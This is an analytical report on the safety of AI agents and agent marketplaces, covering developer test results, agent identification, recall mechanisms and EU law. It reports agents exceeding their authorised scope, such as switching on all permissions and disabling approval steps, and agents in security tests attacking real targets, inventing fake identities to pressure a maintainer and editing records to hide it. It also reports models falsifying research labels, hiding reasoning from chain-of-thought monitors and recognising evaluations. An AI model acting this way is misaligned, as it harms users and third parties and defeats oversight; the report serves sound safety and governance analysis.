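The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated offices with email, sales software and a browser. It deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing, though every task had a safe solution. Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, 18.8 per cent of the time, and Astra 3.4 per cent. OpenAI's products also give the model a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to stop and ask the user. With that policy, the rates were 8.0 per cent for Sol and 3.0 per cent for Astra.

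OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave in real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to agents, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each write a new one. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags at that level and Astra 34, a fall of 53 per cent. With so few flags, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent, even assuming the flags were independent.

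In one flagged incident that would worry a marketplace operator, a user asked Astra for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Without asking the user, Astra switched on every action available to the helper in three connected systems and turned off the approval step.

All of these are OpenAI's measurements of its own product, and there is a particular reason to doubt the coding result. The monitor relied on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the measured fall may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The office tests should suffer less from this problem, because a payment can be observed without reading the model's reasoning.

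The number of failures can still rise after a real fall in the failure rate, because the total is the number of tasks multiplied by the rate. If use grows $g$ times, the rate has to fall to $1/g$ of its old value just to keep the total steady. The table uses the growth of DeepSeek Harness, whose daily users multiplied by about 5.7 in five weeks, to show how much improvement a popular agent would need, although DeepSeek Harness itself runs on other models.

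| OpenAI's measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Total failures if use grows 5.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes in office tests, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | About the same |
| Unwanted outcomes in office tests, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.1 times as many |
| Level 3 flags in simulated coding | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.7 times as many |

A model could become twice as reliable and still cause more trouble in total. Each user would be better off, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to install an agent, but a regulator or a bank's fraud department would care more about the total.

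The table also shows that Sol's failure rate fell by more than half when OpenAI added about a page of instructions to the harness. A hobbyist who builds an agent on the same model and publishes it on an open registry may not write such instructions, and the agent's users would then get the higher failure rate.

### Limits that change during the job

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer. In one test, a dot received a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. The limits on what it could do often changed without the user saying so, and it had to work out the new ones from business records and earlier decisions. The dot went beyond its task in 8.6 per cent of samples with five intermediate tasks and in 19.7 per cent of those with ten.

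If an agent has the same chance $p$ of overstepping in every task, its chance of doing so at least once in $k$ tasks is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The shorter test had seven tasks, so violations in 8.6 per cent of samples imply that $p$ is about 1.3 per cent. At that rate, about 14 per cent of samples in the twelve-task test should have contained violations, but OpenAI observed nearly 20 per cent. The difference might be due to chance, or agents might become more likely to commit violations as old permissions accumulate. Even if $p$ stayed at 1.3 per cent, an agent would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one violation in 100 tasks. Most ordinary tasks would be easier than these, because OpenAI built the test around shifting limits.

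OpenAI found no severe violations in this test and rated the violations it did find as moderate. Its examples include carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. That may be moderate inside one company, but a bookkeeper whose agent put one client's figures into another client's report could lose both clients.

The number of tasks seems to matter more than the time available. In a separate test, Astra met a warning that prohibited an action and tried to get round it 17.2 per cent of the time with four simulated minutes, and 15.4 per cent with four hours. Dots also passed all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions. A harness could use this by restating the current permissions at the start of each task.

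Dots did even better under long exposure to attackers. An OpenAI model wrote 16,600 malicious emails, which dots received along with 33,400 harmless ones, and none of the malicious emails succeeded. This is good evidence that dots resist instructions from strangers. It is weaker evidence that they would resist a malicious extension, because the user has installed the extension and the agent is supposed to follow its instructions.

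### Thirteen autonomous agents, four published tests

OpenAI at least publishes these numbers. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 67 agents mentioned earlier, found that developers disclosed plenty about what their agents could do but little about how they managed the risks. Fewer than 10 per cent of developers reported an external safety evaluation.

The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers only 30 agents but examines each in more depth. Its researchers chose widely used products because those probably have the greatest effect. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, 1,350 in all, and found no public answer for 198, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The *2025 AI Agent Index* reports that 135 of the 240 entries on safety, or 56 per cent, were blank. If those 135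 are among the 198, only about 6 per cent of the other entries were blank.

Thirteen of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had what the researchers consider frontier levels of autonomy. According to the index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of these: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Only one of the five Chinese agents in the index had a published safety framework or compliance standard.

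The two editions don't show whether disclosure is improving, because they measured different things in different samples. The first counted external evaluations and put the figure below 10 per cent. The second counted evaluations specific to the agent, whoever carried them out, and found them for four agents out of 30, or 13 per cent. It also covered popular products from rich companies, which should disclose more than a broad sample would. To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask the same questions about the same agents in two different years. Meanwhile, 24 of the 30 agents came out or gained major new powers in 2024 and 2025, so an agent's published test may describe an older version.

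Leon Staufer, who led the 2025 edition, complains that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by testing only the underlying language model. In OpenAI's office tests, a confirmation policy substantially changed Sol's results, which supports his criticism. Nearly all the indexed agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so their developers can easily cite another company's safety document and leave their own tools and permissions untested.

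A marketplace could require a published test before listing an agent, which would take far fewer resources than testing every agent itself. However, an agent can be unsafe despite having a published test, or well behaved without one.

### Tests that reached real people

OpenAI confirmed that the agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. They had been working on very hard problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark.

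Anthropic disclosed later that month that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during its own security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. They also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. Anthropic then searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic already knew of four incidents by then, and the review found no others as severe. That is reassuring, though a Claude model was checking other Claude models.

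The best-described case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

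In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

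By these figures, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) went wrong, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs. But 21 per cent is probably higher than the rate at which Mythos 5 would start such an attack independently, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The messages invited others on the same challenge to collaborate and gave instructions for reusing the agent's accounts.

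AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in public versions, and gave the agents internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, the task listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules.

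The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. The set-up did make some kind of attack likely, but it does less to explain why an agent, without being asked, invented people to deceive a volunteer. AISI also saw this behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

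AISI then used what it had learned to build a safer test. It simulated a difficult security challenge in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models stood in for the internet, so no real system was within reach. The classifiers were again off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

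OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure from AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. It is unclear why the two figures differ. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the card's figure fell to two in 500. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but people who install agents from a marketplace will rarely write them that carefully.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A user who clicks "allow" out of habit gives an agent a similar reply.

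These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target beside some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. Sol attacked it 55.4 per cent of the time and Astra never did. So Astra looks much better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's simulated hacking test and much worse in the other.

Skill could explain part of this. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, and a weaker model may have tried and failed more often. Astra may also have attacked more freely because it suspected that AISI's internet was fake, which AISI names as the main limitation of its results. A more worrying possibility is that training taught Astra to avoid one familiar kind of misconduct without making it more cautious in general. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on environments built to match its planted-target test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised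 actions in other tasks. The published results don't establish which explanation is right, but they do show that a large improvement on one alignment test may not carry over to a similar one.

OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of attack AISI had simulated, although this seems to be the site's own interpretation. The decision is evidence for both sides. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because an internal test found a fault, which is how testing is supposed to work, but the fault was in a successor to the model that OpenAI had called its better-aligned one a few weeks earlier.

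The pause in releases was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI says the model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance.

On 1 December, AISI published results for a pre-release version without those safeguards. It tested the model on a simulated company network that it had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Sol never succeeded. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error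 gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

This test measured skill rather than alignment, since AISI had asked the models to break in. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra ignored its limits only as often as its predecessor, it would be more dangerous, because a more skilful agent does more damage when it fails in the same way. Running AISI's supply-chain simulation on both models would help to show whether alignment had improved along with skill.

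### Claude repairs other models

Alignment research may also be speeding up, because AI models have started to do some of it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and learned from the results, and they outperformed human researchers. The team argues that alignment research has far more promising ideas than people to try them. If so, agents that can test those ideas would remove a bottleneck.

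In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) moved on to failures that matter in everyday products. It covered ten that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). For each failure, an automated researcher devised training methods and data, trained a model with them, measured the result and tried again. It had to reduce the failure while largely preserving the model's general ability.

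According to Anthropic, Claude found a fix for all ten. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the researchers had held back, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practised on. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

Anthropic reported these results about its own model, but the held-back benchmarks make them more convincing than a score on the training target alone. If the results hold up, a developer could fix a known fault in days and pass the fix on to every agent that uses its model.

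But the method depends on a benchmark, and benchmarks tend to be built after incidents. AISI built its supply-chain simulation after agents had attacked real projects, and it calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open question. An automated researcher might also raise its score without fixing the fault. AISI reported in July that it found cheating in every cyber capability evaluation it had run.

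It is also uncertain whether a model will do safety research honestly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's models a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. But Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41 per cent of samples at one high setting, and warns that this makes the low rates weak evidence either way.

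### The missing denominator

No marketplace rule would have prevented the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI was running the agents in tests whose operators had deliberately removed safeguards. The agents had not come from a store, and nobody had installed an extension. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The incidents are therefore not proof that app stores are distributing rogue agents.

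AISI's tests of unfiltered models still matter to a marketplace, because the agents it distributes often run on the same families of models. A publisher can also recreate some of the test conditions by accident, since hard tasks, wide access and vague instructions are common outside laboratories. Public versions mainly add classifiers, and people can run open-weight models without them. In July, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The comparison didn't measure how readily the open models exceed their instructions, but it suggests that the unfiltered set-up AISI had to arrange specially may become ordinary on some people's computers within a year.

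A store's own testing may not show whether an agent is aligned. In April, AISI ran OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the people running it. An agent that can do this could probably also recognise a store's review, which was Cohen's worry about testing. More time in use may reveal more than a longer review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that an earlier Mythos model went through a 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic's staff could use it widely as an agent. Its most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

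The number of serious unsanctioned actions per 100,000 tasks in ordinary use, counted the same way for every developer, would show whether alignment is keeping pace with deployment. It should be reported with the model version, harness, installed extensions and job length. A count of incidents alone is not enough, because ten bad runs out of 122 is a far higher rate than ten out of ten million. AISI's study of 177,000 agent tools showed that research on ordinary use is possible, but it measured what people use agents for, not how often agents take unsanctioned actions.

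OpenAI already has much of what it would need. It monitors for misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools. If ordinary users' tasks produced flags as often as the simulated coding tasks did, a random sample of 100,000 tasks would contain about 63 serious flags. One person could check those in four days at half an hour each. The checker would also need to read some unflagged tasks, since a monitor that relies on the chain of thought will miss more misaligned behaviour as models learn to leave things out of it. For agents on open harnesses, no single company sees every task, so the figures would have to come from users who agree to share their logs.

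## Can a distributed agent be traced and recalled?

Even if users of an open harness shared their logs, somebody would still have to act on them. When an agent or extension turns out to be harmful after thousands of people have installed it, those responsible for responding need to stop the copies in use and identify the publisher. How much they can do depends mostly on whose computers the copies run on.

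### Four ways to stop an agent

Delisting removes an item from a marketplace, so new users can't install it from there. Remote disabling stops copies that people already have. Withdrawing credentials cancels the keys and permissions that give an agent access to a bank account or a mailbox. Cutting off the model leaves the harness running, but without a model to choose its next action.

| Set-up | Delisting | Remote disabling | Withdrawing credentials | Cutting off the model |
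|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hosted by its developer | Stops new users only | Works, because the developer controls the servers | Works for the user's accounts with other companies | Works |
| Extension inside a hosted assistant | Stops new users only | Works, because the assistant's operator controls the harness | Works for the user's accounts with other companies | Works, but stops the whole assistant |
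| Extension installed on a user's computer | Stops new installations from that marketplace | Works only if the harness has such a function and the user leaves it on | Works for online accounts, but not for files on the computer | Works if the agent uses a hosted model, until the user switches to another |
| Open-weight model on private hardware | Stops new downloads from that hub | Only the owner can do it | Works for online accounts | Only the owner can do it |

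None of these measures undoes harm already done. Cutting off the model would have left the ClawHavoc malware running, and its victims still had to change their passwords.

Withdrawing credentials is useful in all four set-ups because the bank or email provider can do it without reaching the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, would make this the main way to end an agent's authority. Revoking that authority would also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, which the agent launches to do part of its work. None of this would require the agent's cooperation. But withdrawing credentials affects only permissions that someone granted and a service still checks. If the expense sorter has sent the user's password to a stranger, the user also has to change the password.

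Stopping an agent suddenly can cause problems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, discusses interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off. It gives the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent only two invitations when its user stops it. The paper suggests that agents prepare for this, for instance with a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. A recall would need such preparations even more, since disabling a popular scheduling extension could leave thousands of appointments half-arranged at once.

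Shavit and colleagues also wanted users to be able to stop an agent's sub-agents along with the agent itself. They suggested that the company running the agent and the owner of the hardware should be able to stop it too, because some users will be unable or unwilling to act. They left open how to keep those companies from using this power against harmless activity.

### Twenty-three skills still identifiable

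On 15 July 2026, Zhao and colleagues looked up the 627 skills they had confirmed as malicious in their April snapshot of ClawHub. Only 23 were still identifiable in the registry, with 19 labelled malicious and four suspicious. If ClawHub was still blocking skills labelled malicious and attaching a warning to suspicious ones, people could install only four of the 627.

The clean-up was less complete outside the two largest accounts. Those accounts had published 552 of the malicious skills, all of which had disappeared. Of the 75 skills from smaller publishers, 23 were still identifiable, or nearly a third. An operator who notices one account with hundreds of near-identical skills can remove them together, but has to find the smaller publishers one at a time.

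These figures come from registry records, and deleting a skill from the registry does not remove installed copies. A deleted skill would look the same in Zhao and colleagues' check whether 5,000 people still ran it or everyone had uninstalled it.

Further copies may remain online, as most of the ClawHavoc skills did in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found a similar problem with code in the programming language Go, which programmers often download through a proxy, a server that keeps its own copies. When the study requested the 74 versions of code matching malicious repositories that had vanished from GitHub, the proxy supplied all of them.

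Even deleting the folder may not remove the skill completely. *OBLIVION* (2026) asks whether an agent could rebuild a revoked skill from what remains around it. An agent that still has notes on how the expense sorter worked, an old script and a general tool for sending files might put together something very similar. The paper therefore argues that checking that the skill's entry is gone is not enough.

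Some agents also rewrite their own skills. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) calls for a log entry whenever a system adds, refines, merges, splits or deletes a skill. Without such a log, an agent could merge the malicious sorter into a larger bookkeeping skill with a new name, and nobody would know to remove it.

Harness makers could reach many installed copies with a recall list. For each dangerous version, the marketplace would publish a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the version's files. Every day the harness would download the list, compare it with the installed extensions and disable any that matched. The comparison would happen on the user's computer, so users would not have to tell a company which extensions they had. Users of DeepSeek's harness share that information by default.

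A recall list would miss computers that stay offline and skills that have changed since installation. A plugin with full access to the harness might also turn off the check against the list. And whoever edits the list could disable a competitor's extension, so users would need to see the reason for each entry and have a way to appeal.

### Identifiers, monitors and logs

Investigators need records to warn the right people and find the publisher. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to obtain such records. It focuses mainly on agents run by a deployer, the company that operates an agent and offers it to users.

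| Measure | What it records | Who holds the information | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent took part, and perhaps which one, with details of its model, permissions, goal and user | The deployer attaches it, and chosen services, other agents or authorities can see it | It can reveal who the user is and what they want |
| Real-time monitoring | It flags suspicious activity and need not store anything | The deployer, or the provider of a tool or service the agent uses | Someone else's software examines private activity as it happens |
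| Activity log | Some or all of what went into the agent and what came out | The deployer and the tool's provider can each keep one | It can preserve private files and messages for a long time |

For example, the expense sorter might request ten years of statements from a bank when its user wants only last month's. With an identifier, the bank would know that an agent had made the request. A monitor could detect the unusual quantity and pause the request until the user confirmed it. The log would help an investigator work out later whether the user, the agent or the extension had caused the request.

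Identifiers can be more or less specific. A website operator may need to know only that an agent is present, while a bank may want to know which agent it is and who is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues propose attaching an "agent card" with such details, and expect riskier activities to justify more detailed cards. A regulator who received complaints about a scam could use the identifier on the transactions to find the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

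Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a limit on spending, because software has to decide immediately. Monitoring can also combine information from many agents. One agent moving its user's savings may not be unusual, but thousands doing so in the same minute could overload a bank.

Logs are more useful for harm that takes time to appear, but they can be expensive to store and slow to analyse. They also have to be kept long enough. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days. The fake wallet app on Google Play stole money for more than five months. If a similar theft by an agent were investigated only after that long, the logs from its early weeks would already have been deleted. Some business customers can also arrange for OpenAI to retain nothing, which protects their secrets but leaves investigators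 with less to examine.

Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people now do themselves, information about the agents will also reveal information about those people. A log of the expense sorter's work could show where its user shops, travels and sees a doctor. They suggest limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. A researcher might get only totals, for instance, while an investigator could obtain a named person's records by showing a compelling need to a third party. Proposals to make such logs compulsory would first have to set these limits.

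### Who is making the request?

The idea of identifying agents is older than most of the marketplaces. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues used the term "attributability" for being able to trace harm back to an agent's user. They imagined giving each running agent a unique identifier, somewhat like a company's registration number. Agents could remain anonymous in many situations, but a bank could demand identification before a transaction. They expected criminals to fake identities, and noted that identification doesn't help victims who never deal with the agent directly, such as the target of a hacker who uses an agent.

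By 2026, few agents identified themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covered 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published the stable names and internet addresses that a website needs to check where a request comes from. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. According to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026), Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity because its product Comet identifies itself as Chrome.

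The best-developed technical answer is Web Bot Auth, described in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). An agent's operator holds a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own web domain. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce the signature without the private key.

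ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index that signed its requests. Google is now testing Web Bot Auth too, but it signs only some requests and tells websites to keep relying mainly on older checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, also recognises signed agents. The paper adds that an ordinary scripted program can use an agent's authenticated identity, so a valid signature does not prove that an AI model is making the decisions.

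A bank could use Web Bot Auth to confirm that ChatGPT Agent had requested a statement, but not to find out which extension had prompted the request. The harness would have to record the extension. If it saved the active extension's fingerprint with each action, an investigator could trace a suspicious request from the bank to the agent's operator, then to the extension and its publisher, though the publisher's account might be stolen.

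Registries of agents are also appearing. The Agent Name Service links agents to internet domain names and has been "running in production since November 2025", according to a GoDaddy executive quoted by GoDaddy and HOL. It supports a log of registrations, updates and revocations. The two companies have proposed regularly publishing a fingerprint of the whole log, so that outsiders could detect whether the operator had secretly changed an old entry. A revocation would warn anyone who checked the log, but it would not switch the agent off.

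ERC-8004, a protocol for the Ethereum blockchain, has three registries. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* explains that one holds identities, another holds feedback from clients, and the third lets agents request independent checks of their work. A blockchain makes records hard to alter, but it would preserve fake feedback too, and ClawHub's download counts have already proved easy to fake.

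Governments have mostly announced plans. China has a national standard for connecting AI agents that is meant to include a common system for managing their identities, and Estonia plans to give agents digital identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. In the United States, the standards agency NIST began an initiative on agents on 17 February 2026. *AI Identity* (2026) lists this initiative alongside a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation.

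The identity specialist Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between the two main standards bodies for the web and the internet than one might expect with so many organisations involved. She later returned to the privacy question in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), after an internet standards meeting in San Francisco where identifying agents was a recurring theme. In that piece, she asked why anyone wants to identify agents and what this means for the people the agents act for.

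To recall an agent, an investigator needs to know which version of which extension acted and who can stop it, but usually not the user's name. Even a perfect identity system would leave the website with a harder decision about whether to let the agent in. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that knowing who is requesting access does not settle that decision. For example, an agent properly signed by an honest company may still be following instructions from a thief's extension.

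### One owner, every switch

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy of 20 mechanisms suggests that companies already have much of the technology for controlling hosted agents. Six monitor activity, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. Fifteen of the 20 have a technical basis in commercial use, including off-switches, since AI providers can already slow, suspend or end a customer's access. Two more could follow within about three years, two need further research and one is speculative.

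A working system of control requires more than a technical basis. A company may be able to suspend an account, for example, without being able to prove to a regulator that it has done so. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 measures as inadequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, mostly because they depend on an AI company's platform, which such a state can do without. The other three offer only partial protection: secure hardware that can prove what is running on it, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and limits on how fast a customer can use a service.

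These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater independently checked seven of the 20 for technical readiness, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports agreement of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That score gives partial credit for near misses, and without that credit it falls to 0.53. The check covered readiness, so the finding about states apparently rests on Ansari's ratings alone. The finding is still plausible, because an AI company can't stop an opponent by suspending accounts if the opponent doesn't need one.

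Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, creates a similar problem for anyone who publishes open weights. A developer might train a model to refuse to send bank statements to strangers, and somebody else could remove that refusal by fine-tuning. Controls outside the model, such as a sandbox, account suspensions and usage limits, can still work unless that person controls them too.

On private hardware, though, the same person can control the model, the harness and the computer, and Ansari notes that no shared system monitors such machines. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for very large deployments, but those companies would not detect a single agent running on a home computer.

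New hardware could help owners who want to restrain their own agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an NVIDIA design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. NVIDIA says the design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. A company could use this to contain an agent it did not fully trust, but a criminal has no reason to install it.

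The services an agent tries to use could still refuse it. A bank could require a recognised identifier before it lets any agent move money, even one running on open weights on a home computer. Chan and colleagues warn that if only large companies could issue these identifiers, people might have to use those companies' agents. They suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates, so that independent users could get identifiers too. An agent might avoid the requirement by posing as a human customer, so the bank would also need to check that a person had approved any large payment.

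## What present law requires of marketplaces

Very little law governs how banks or marketplaces treat agents, because legislators wrote most of the current rules for websites, phone apps and physical goods. A bank that turns away unidentified agents is therefore following its own policy. Some of the existing rules do apply to agent marketplaces. In Europe, they are fairly strict for large commercial stores and looser for volunteer registries. In the United States, a 1996 statute shields both from most claims about what other people publish.

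### Distributors under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on distributors. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the system's provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. Supplying the system for free also counts if done as part of a commercial activity. A store that lists another company's agent and takes a commission would plausibly be a distributor.

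*Article 24* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives distributors duties only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Before listing an agent that ranks CVs, for example, a store must check that the agent has a CE marking (its maker's claim that it meets EU requirements), a declaration of conformity and instructions. If the store has reason to think the agent doesn't meet the requirements, it must not list it. If it finds out after listing, it must correct, withdraw or recall the agent, or ensure that someone else does. If the agent also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the store must immediately inform the authorities.

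These checks mostly cover paperwork. The store has to judge the agent on "the information in its possession", so it doesn't have to test the agent. A store that knows little about its listings will seldom have reason to suspect a problem with any of them.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay allows time to prepare technical standards and other support.

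Even then, the Act will be hard to apply to extensions. A skill that is just a page of English is probably not an AI system by itself, since it does nothing until a model reads it. But it could turn a general assistant into a CV-ranking system. The Act treats anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider, with far heavier duties than a distributor. It does not settle whether that person is the skill's publisher or the employer who installed it. A store can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains.

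### Reports, names and secure defaults

The Digital Services Act (DSA) matters more at present. It has applied in full since 17 February 2024 and covers services that store and publish other people's material for users in the EU, wherever they are based. ClawHub and Hugging Face appear to fit that description. A registry that charges nothing and carries no advertising could argue that it is exempt, because the Act covers only services normally provided for payment.

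The DSA does not require a host to inspect uploads, and it bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor them. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about. Article 16 requires it to let anyone report such material electronically. A report that makes the illegality obvious to a careful host counts as knowledge, and the host must then act quickly or risk liability. The DSA sets no deadline in hours.

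Only signed-in users can use ClawHub's reporting button. Article 16 gives everyone the right to report, so an accountant's client whose bank statements have leaked should be able to report the expense sorter without opening an account. ClawHub would comply if it also took such reports by email.

Platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders have further duties. Article 30 requires them to collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details, and to make best efforts to check them. Under Article 32, a platform that learns it has carried an illegal product must tell the consumers who bought it in the previous six months. European law therefore already has a partial equivalent of Bouzoukas's proposals for verified publishers and notices to users. But a trader is someone acting in the course of business, so the bookkeeper may not be one if she gives her sorter away.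 Platforms run by firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of at most €10 million are exempt from both duties.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required software manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, their products must also have secure default settings. Distributors will have to check for the CE marking and report significant risks.

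A harness that lets extensions read the whole disk unless the user changes a setting would be hard to reconcile with the Act's rule on defaults. However, the Act exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and its introductory text states that merely hosting software in an open repository does not make the host a distributor. The rules on checking products may therefore apply to Apple but not to ClawHub, whose checks are weaker.

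### Europe's new liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for defective products, including software, without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the EU published a correction in May. Consumers will sue under the national laws that put the directive into effect.

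The directive covers only some kinds of damage: death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. A skill that deletes family photographs causes damage it covers, but one that copies passwords probably does not, because the originals remain intact. An emptied cryptocurrency wallet is also hard to describe as damaged property. The ClawHavoc attackers wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, so the directive would have done little for most of their victims. Victims might still have claims under data protection or national law, which the directive leaves in place.

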